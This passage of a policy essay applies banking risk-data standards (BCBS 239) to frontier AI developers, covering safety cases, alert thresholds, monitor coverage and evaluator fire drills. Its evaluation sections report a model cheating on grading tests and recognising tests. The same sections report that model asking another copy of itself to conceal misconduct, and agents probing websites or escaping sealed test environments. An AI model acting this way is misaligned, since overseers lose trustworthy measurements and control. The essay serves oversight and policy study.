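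The tracing also has to work forwards. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026, adds that developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. If a checkpoint turns out to be deceptive, the developer can find the models that learned from its output. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody, including the agents, can alter them.

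With the register, definitions and records in place, software can start the tests automatically. It should run them when a new checkpoint appears, when a model gets a new tool, and on a fixed date even if nothing seems to have changed. It then compares the results with the developer's limits and sends people only the exceptions, such as a breach, a sudden jump, a missing test or a result that conflicts with another.

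In a hypothetical example, a developer saves a model checkpoint at 12 a.m. on Monday. The tests finish by 8 p.m., and software compares the scores with the limits overnight. On Tuesday, staff review the four results the software flagged and find that one comes from a broken test. They correct it, a senior manager signs the report, and the directors have it by 6 p.m., 42 hours after the checkpoint was saved.

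### What people sign

The directors still have to decide whether the model is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers organise this decision around a safety case, a report that sets out evidence and arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Airlines and nuclear plants already use them. The argument may fail when the use changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which rethinks AI safety cases from a safety engineering perspective, also defines them by context. For example, a case for a model without internet access would not cover the same model with it.

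*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, another 2024 proposal, borrowed methods from self-driving cars to keep safety cases up to date. It linked the claims in a case to measured indicators so that a developer could revise the case partly automatically. For example, a case might claim that a model can't break into a well-defended network, with a score below 20% on a hacking test as evidence. If the next checkpoint scores 25%, the software marks the claim as unsupported, and someone must find better evidence, add a safeguard or stop relying on the claim.

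OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of this kind. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The paper's guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model.

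*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of how people would approve a case. Someone outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissenting report, and the training team must answer it. The head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a high-priority alert goes unanswered past its deadline, the run pauses automatically. The developer must also have a plan to pause every run that relied on a case if a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermines that case.

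The automatic pause is an important change because the run no longer continues if nobody responds. The vetoes are less certain to work because the people who hold them are also responsible for the company's progress. OpenAI does want responsibility for safety to count in their performance reviews. The vetoes still go further than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which lets the company's leadership reject the internal review group's advice, with oversight from a board committee.

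OpenAI says it has since put parts of the guidelines into practice. By November, it required an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acted as an agent, and a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to customers.

Human approval limits how fast the process can run. In the invented example, the tests take 20 of the 42 hours, so the report would still be 22 hours old if the tests were instant. Anthropic has met the same limit in programming, where human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A developer could remove the human reviewers from the risk report, but then software would decide what the directors learn about other software.

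### How much a stale figure misses

How quickly a report is needed depends on how fast the measured quantity grows. If the quantity doubles every D months and the newest figure is A months old, the current value is the reported value multiplied by 2^(A/D).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of task that AI systems can complete. METR measures this length by how long a skilled person would need for the task, and calls it a model's time horizon. At that rate, a quarterly report that takes a month to produce can understate the current time horizon by a factor of two, because its data can be four months old just before the next report arrives. The data in a weekly report that takes two days to produce is at most nine days old, so the report understates the time horizon by about 5%.

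The developer also needs time to respond, for example to add a safeguard or stop a training run. Call this time R. The quantity keeps growing until the response takes effect, so by then it has reached the reported value multiplied by 2^((A+R)/D). To stay within the limit, the developer must sound the alert when the reported value reaches

alert level = limit × 2^(−(A+R)/D)

The next table applies the formula with D = 4 and response times of a month and a week.

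| Report | Greatest age (A) | True value ÷ reported value | Alert level, R = 1 month | Alert level, R = 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, takes a month | 4 months | 2.00 | 42% of limit | 48% of limit |
| Monthly, takes two weeks | 1.5 months | 1.29 | 65% | 75% |
| Weekly, takes two days | 9 days | 1.05 | 80% | 91% |
| Daily, ready the next day | 2 days | 1.01 | 83% | 95% |

If a developer needs a month to build a new safeguard and wants it in place before its models can do 40-hour tasks, it must start when a quarterly report shows them doing tasks of about 17 hours, or when a weekly report shows about 32 hours. If progress then slows, the developer with the quarterly report will have started much too early. Faster reporting lets a company work closer to its limit without crossing it.

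If the response takes a month, going from weekly to daily reports raises the alert level by only about three points. With weekly reports, cutting the response from a month to a week raises the alert level by 11 points. Once figures are no more than a few days old, a developer gains more by preparing safeguards in advance than by reporting more often. This doesn't apply when an agent is breaking into a server, because minutes matter then and the growth rate of a benchmark is irrelevant.

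The four-month doubling measures capability, not risk. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as likely to cause a disaster, because the risk also depends on its safeguards, what it can access and who uses it. The formula also doesn't fit every capability score. A success rate, for example, can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%. A new tool may also raise a model's abilities overnight, which a smooth curve wouldn't predict.

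The doubling time can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew 90% faster after April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Another 40% acceleration would shorten a four-month doubling time to about 2.9 months. The quarterly report's alert level would then have to drop from 42% to 30% of the limit, and a developer that kept the old level would respond too late. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, the alert level could rise to 61%. A developer has to keep re-estimating the doubling time, which is easier with weekly figures than with quarterly ones.

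### When a fresh figure is wrong

All of this assumes that the measured value is right. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got three very different results, depending on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work, and it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

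| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. At one doubling every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress. Even METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave an interval whose upper end was eight times its lower end, a difference of a year's progress. Replacing a four-month-old report with a weekly one corrects an error of about a factor of two, so in this case better measurement would have helped more than faster reporting.

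An automated pipeline would need one rule for cheating, which a developer could choose and apply to every checkpoint, but the trend could still mislead. Suppose the next checkpoint is no more capable but cheats less, and honestly solves some of the tasks the last one cheated on. Its time horizon would rise under the standard method, and the directors would mistake a change in behaviour for progress. The report should therefore give the rate of cheating next to the score, along with the range of results under different rules. METR adds that the wording of the task and the test instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

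METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement is reasonable, but no pipeline would have produced it. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. This requirement did not change METR's conclusions, but METR noted that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

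A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of tasks unless it recognises a test, in which case it always follows them. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured violation rate is 10% × 20% = 2%. If the next checkpoint recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although the model is no safer. Running the test every hour would narrow the error bars but would not correct the underestimate.

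This makes a falling indicator hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR argues that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell real improvement from better hiding, which a traditional test before release doesn't give them.

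The September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block a run. They also advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's written reasoning during training, so that it doesn't learn to hide its intentions there. Monitors depend on that reasoning, but it doesn't always reflect a model's real motives, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Pachocki said OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it. A developer could check whether the reasoning is reliable by comparing what a model writes with what it does, but this is slower than reading a monitor's score.

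Capability scores can also overstate what a model can do at work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the company tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee. Models might therefore reach a limit based on the index alone before they are as useful, or as dangerous, as their scores suggest. A developer would need to test models on real work occasionally to find out how well the scores match what they can do.

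Frequent testing adds some risk, because each test gives an agent another chance to misbehave. Epoch AI lists three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its website during another organisation's alignment evaluation, and the Hugging Face intrusion also began in a test. After that intrusion, OpenAI paused research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. The pause cut off some evidence about OpenAI's newest models just when the company needed it. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into secure environments, while many other jobs waited.

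## Which parts of the banking standard would work for AI developers?

Ten of the eleven Principles for banks would work for AI developers, but seven of those would need changes. They would work best for counting and locating things, such as agents that are running, and worst for measuring how dangerous a model is.

| Principle | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance | Transferable | Any company's directors can approve rules for risk data, pay for the work and have someone independent check it |
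| 2. Systems | With changes | Models, checkpoints and agents need common identifiers, and agents must not be able to alter the records |
| 3. Accuracy of data | With changes | Staff can check a list of agents against network logs, but can only compare a test score with other tests |
| 4. Completeness | With changes | One register can cover every model and agent, but no total can cover every kind of risk |
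| 5. Timeliness | With changes | Logs can be minutes old and human trials months old, so each figure needs a date |
| 6. Ad hoc requests | Transferable | Finding every agent with internet access is a search through records, like finding every loan to one country |
| 7. Accuracy of reports | Not transferable | The Principle calls for exact figures, and most figures on models' abilities are rough estimates |
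| 8. Coverage of reports | With changes | Capabilities, safeguards, security and agents' conduct replace capital and liquidity |
| 9. Clarity | Transferable | Directors of both kinds of company need plain explanations |
| 10. Frequency | With changes | A new checkpoint or tool should trigger a report, as well as the calendar |
| 11. Distribution | With changes | Some test results could help an attacker, so fewer people should see them |

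Principle 7 would not work for AI developers because the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wanted reports to "reflect risk in an exact manner". METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ widely, and there is no ledger to check them against to find out which is right. A bank relies on approximations for part of its report, but an AI developer would need them for almost every figure on what its models can do.

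### Who has compared AI developers with banks

The comparison reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) had already recommended starting with high-level principles for AI developers and closely overseeing how companies followed them, perhaps with some regulators permanently in the developers' offices.

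In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research institute GovAI, Wills traces supervision to banking and defines it by two powers. Supervisors can gather private information without first opening an investigation, and they have discretion to act on it, for example by delaying a product.

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, argued in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) for a new regulator with examiners inside each leading laboratory. He would borrow the secret scenarios of American bank stress tests, requiring each company to show that its staff could override or switch off its systems in a crisis it had not seen in advance. The OCC limits a lead examiner to five years at one bank, and Hughes would set the limit at three years for AI examiners.

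Other proposals use different parts of financial regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that laws should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. Bank supervisors similarly oversee the bank rather than each loan. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerages under a government regulator. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the White House was reviewing a similar plan within days.

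Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) covers banking rules in the most detail. It proposes AI counterparts for six mechanisms from Basel III, the capital and liquidity rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The six include capital buffers, stricter rules for the most important institutions, and "living wills", which are plans for winding up a failing bank. Risk data aggregation is not among them. None of these writers appears to have proposed applying BCBS 239 itself, though somebody else may have. The omission matters because an examiner inside a company can read only the records the company keeps.

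Critics of the comparison mostly distrust the people who would run such a system. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that critics compare letting AI companies write the rules to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them.

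Supporters accept part of this. Hughes conceded that bank examiners had sometimes identified a danger without acting effectively on it, and Wills warned that supervisors may defer to companies that could pay them far more. Lawfare, discussing a body like FINRA, argued that careful rules on how it is governed and how it relates to its supervising agency could limit both industry control and stifling regulation. Weak supervisors are also a reason to write data requirements precisely, because a supervisor needs less nerve to report that a list arrived two days late than to argue that a company is reckless.

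### Risks that don't add up

A developer can't add a 40% success rate on hacking tasks to a 2% rate of breaking rules the way a bank can add two loans. Mehta points out that capability also has no accounting identity to audit, like the rule that a bank's assets must equal its debts plus capital. Because of that rule, a missing loan can leave a gap that an auditor notices, whereas a missing test result leaves no such gap.

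Mehta proposes a common unit anyway, called effective compute-at-risk:

score = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many users and systems it can affect. Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.01, because it runs in a sealed test environment. Its score, C × A × R, is 0.8. If its agents find a way out and R is really 0.3, the score is 24, thirty times as high. Mehta would set a minimum R for highly capable models, so that a sealed environment never counts as free of risk. But a minimum of 0.05 would raise the score only from 0.8 to 4, a sixth of the true figure.

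The invented model resembles OpenAI's agents in July, which were supposed to have no direct internet access. A single score can leave out the most important assumption behind it.

Banks' risk totals are less reliable than they look, however. Risk-weighted assets are estimates, and Credit Suisse's model badly underestimated its exposure to Archegos. BCBS 239 also doesn't require banks to measure all risks in one unit. Many of the figures an AI developer's directors need are counts, such as running copies of a model or unresolved alerts, which can be added together.

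A developer would probably do best to keep a separate limit for each danger. It would also need to look for combinations of risk factors, because a model with moderate hacking skills, internet access and no monitor may be more dangerous than a model with stronger skills in a sealed environment. Under Principle 4, banks should be able to break their totals down in several ways for a similar reason.

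### Access without a licence

Banks need a licence, and their supervisors can read internal documents at any time. Most AI developers have no such supervisor, so there is nobody to carry out the three Principles on supervision. Wills proposes a law requiring companies to accept supervision before they train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. In GovAI's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the abstract of a longer paper, Wills limits supervision to cases where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim and the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion.

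Governments may already have more power than the written rules suggest. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is accurate, developers can't prepare their data to meet those criteria. This would be nearly the reverse of BCBS 239, whose requirements are public and whose harsher penalties are rare.

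Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, doubts that governments can regulate frontier development in the traditional way, partly because they can't verify what developers do. The New Indian Express contrasts AI with missiles, which a satellite can count. From outside, a data centre training a model's successor looks the same as one answering users' questions.

This is a strong argument against a treaty that countries would have to check from a distance. It is weaker against a standard modelled on BCBS 239, because bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. An examiner with access to an AI developer's records could check its list of agents, but wouldn't have access to the records of a rival developer in another country.

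Most banks did not fully comply even though they had licences and well-informed supervisors. The lack of a supervisor is therefore a reason to expect slower progress at AI developers, but not to reject the requirements. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threat of punishment keeps supervisors from becoming "mere well-informed spectators" to a disaster.

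### Newer systems, faster products

Most AI developers have newer systems than banks, so they can build the register into the program that starts each agent, as OpenAI has begun to do with Control Room.

A loan may stay on a bank's books for years, while an agent may finish its work in half an hour. Mehta notes that AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters, much faster than credit cycles, which leaves supervisors less time for judgement. A bank reassesses its risk data when it launches a product, but a developer that followed the same practice and gave its models a new tool every week would have to reassess its data every week.

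The speed makes automatic records more useful, because nobody could keep such a list by hand. It also means the advantage of new systems may not last. If each research team builds its own platform for running agents, the developer will soon have the same problem as the bank with too many data lakes.

### Figures that someone wants to look good

Unlike a loan, an AI model may recognise a test, cheat on it or tamper with a log. Banks have some experience with being misled, as Credit Suisse probably was by Archegos. They commonly respond by separating duties, so that the trader who takes a position doesn't set its official value. A developer could do the same by using network logs that an agent can't edit instead of the agent's own account of its work. This separation is harder to maintain when copies of one model write code, grade other models and monitor agents.

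Companies also have reasons to improve a figure without reducing the risk. Suppose a developer aims to monitor 95% of its agents, but 100 of its 1,000 agents have no monitor. It could raise coverage from 90% to 95% by starting another 1,000 harmless agents with monitors, and the same 100 agents would still be unmonitored. Directors should therefore see the number of unmonitored agents as well as the percentage.

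Mehta considers gaming of this kind the most important structural weakness of the proposed AI scores, and borrows a remedy from banking. Banks had chosen favourable assumptions in their own models to reduce their risk-weighted assets, so the Basel Committee set a floor at 72.5% of the standard method's result. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's own model gives €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Mehta proposes that AI developers disclose both their own score and a standard one, so that outsiders can see the difference. Surprise questions also help, because a company can't prepare its figures for a question it doesn't expect.

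### Data worth stealing

A list of agents that have internet access but no monitor would be very useful to an attacker. Wills warns that access to companies' information could make supervisors a target for hackers. Mehta also worries that the government might use safety reports to watch a company's capabilities, demand hidden access to its models or punish a company that had fallen out of favour. The proposed protections include a law limiting what officials may do with the data, and reports that leave out model weights and user data.

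Secrecy can also keep safety information from the people who need it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Staff who don't know what they may tell an evaluator are likely to say less, so a developer should state in writing what they may share before an evaluator arrives.

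Banks have long given supervisors confidential data about their customers, so sensitivity alone is a poor reason for a developer to refuse to share data with an evaluator. But a leaked method for disabling a safeguard could do more damage than a leaked loan file. The evaluator could read such material on the developer's premises and take away only totals.

### A 24-hour fire drill

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment, as on its models. A fire drill could test that coverage. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

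Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, an outside evaluator asks a developer for a list of every agent running at that moment with outside network access, due in 24 hours. The list must give each agent's model, its permissions and whether a monitor covers it. An agent has outside access if it can send data to any computer the company doesn't control, even through another system.

| Where the agents run | Agents with outside access | Covered by a monitor | Hours until the figures are ready |
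|---|---|---|---|
| Main platform | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Research computers | 600 | 450 | 9 |
| "Sealed" test environments | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| A contractor's servers | 300 | Unknown | 60 |
| Total | 5,100 | At least 4,450 | 60 |

The main platform has a register, so its figures take an hour to produce. The research computers use separate software that records each job but not the model version, so staff spend the day matching jobs to models.

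The first search misses the test environments because their agents have no permission to use the internet. The agents can still reach it through a shared server that supplies software components. Staff find this route only when they compare the network logs with the register. The contractor keeps its own records, uses different names for the models and replies on Thursday evening.

On Wednesday morning the developer reports 4,600 agents, of which 4,450 (97%) have a monitor. The true total is 5,100, so the report omits about 10% of the agents. The 500 omitted agents are among the 650 that have no confirmed monitor, so the true coverage may be as low as 87%. The same neglect kept those agents off both the register and the monitoring system, which is why the omissions are concentrated where the risk is highest.

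Counting at the wrong time can also give the wrong answer. If agents on the main platform run for half an hour on average, 8,000 new ones with outside access start every hour, or 192,000 a day. A team that counts the agents running on the research computers at 6 p.m. will count a different set of agents. To answer the question, the developer needs records of what was running at 9 a.m.

The developer should also settle definitions before the drill, as a bank does with its data dictionary. For example, if an agent starts five helpers, one system may count one agent and another may count six.

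An evaluator should penalize a developer less for a late source it discloses than for one it hides. If the developer had reported 4,600 and said that it was still waiting for the contractor and had not checked the test environments, its directors could have cut off both until the figures arrived. Without that warning, they would have seen 97% coverage and probably done nothing.

The evaluator may also miss some omissions, so it should compare the list with a source that the developer's agent teams don't control, such as records of the company's internet connections.

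### A smaller standard for AI developers

Banks had to cover all their material risks at once, but AI developers could start with five kinds of data:

- every model and checkpoint in use, and where its copies are running
- every agent with outside network access, and its permissions
- every model or agent that no monitor covers
- the latest result against each capability limit, with its date
- every serious alert that nobody has resolved

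A short list may not cover the next problem. Mehta would review the reporting format at least once a year and allow emergency changes. Surprise questions also cover some of what the list omits, and a developer with these five sets of records could answer many of them. A longer list would be harder to draw up because each item needs a definition. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

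Each of the five needs a named executive as its owner, who must explain the figures and correct them. The owner should be able to cut off any agent that isn't on the register, because an owner without authority is only someone for the company to blame. This will annoy researchers whose experiments stop, and some will look for ways around it.

Someone independent also has to check the owner's work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) found that no frontier developer seemed to have internal auditors at the time. BCBS 239 separates auditors from the technical staff who validate the data, but a young company could begin with one independent group that reports directly to the board.

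Outsiders should run the drills without warning, because banks overrated their own compliance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators work inside developers continuously, with the same access as staff who do similar work. It puts agent monitoring and agents' permissions, which the drills cover, among the first things to assess.

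It will be hard to find outsiders who don't depend on the company. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the AI developers they assess. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California now has one law on standards for evaluators' organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. Evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they assess, the article adds.

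A public body could choose the evaluators and bill the developers. A fire drill is also easier to judge fairly than a general safety review, because the evaluator mainly records how long the developer took to answer and which agents were missing from the answer.

The drill could still become a box-ticking exercise. A developer might have a team whose only job is to answer evaluators, while its directors keep using old figures. Hughes acknowledges that governments have sometimes reduced bank supervision to checklists. The evaluator can make this harder by changing the question each time, asking at weekends and requiring the developer to answer from the system that produces its directors' reports.

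Publishing the results would put pressure on developers that banks have mostly not faced. For each developer, the evaluator could publish the hours taken, the number of agents reported and the number found later. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

However, publishing the results can make a developer that helps the evaluator search thoroughly look worse than one that doesn't, because the evaluator will find more omissions. The results should therefore state which records the evaluator checked. Publication may also have less effect than in banking because, as Mehta notes, AI developers have no equivalent of the lenders and trading partners who continually adjust what they charge a bank as its risk changes.

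The standard would also cost money. If the register and the drills needed 20 engineers at $1 million each, the $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold in the American state laws, and 0.1% for one with $20 billion. Mehta warns that heavy compliance costs can protect large companies from smaller competitors, and would tie the requirements to a developer's capabilities and reach. A smaller developer with only forty agents could run the same drill with a spreadsheet.

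### Growth that depends on passing

Paragraphs 80 and 81 of BCBS 239 set out supervisors' power to limit the growth of a bank with poor risk data, but supervisors have rarely used it. An AI version of this power could stop a developer from adding agents with outside access, or from using its next model internally, until the developer passed the drill.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a related condition as the last of its five principles for AI legislation. Authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Amodei would tie growth to safeguards, whereas the banking rule ties it to data. A developer could need both tests, because good safeguards are of little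 use on agents it doesn't know it is running.

The drill need not slow a well-run company. Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successors, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. The developer could complete the drill during either wait, since even the slow answer in the invented drill took only 60 hours. Anthropic has accepted a longer delay to improve its next model's security and alignment, moving the start of training from November to January, at least six weeks.

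A failed drill would cost more, and foreign competitors would not have to stop. A limit on growth also depends on evaluators having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this problem with a proposal for CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would hardly restrain them. If they had to wait instead, the shortage of staff could delay the whole industry. Either problem would be smaller for a drill than for a full evaluation, because a drill needs a few people for several days.

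This kind of condition is far too weak for some critics. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". A developer could list every agent in an hour and still be training a model that nobody could control. Companies that regard the risks as manageable will object that the condition is too strong, especially if one missing spreadsheet can stop a training run worth billions of dollars.

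A narrower limit would answer part of the companies' objection. The evaluator would restrict only the activity the developer failed to account for, so other work could continue, including safety research in secure environments. In the invented drill, the developer could keep running up to 4,600 agents with outside access, the number it reported on time. It could add more once it had put the other 500 on its register and shown that a monitor covered them.
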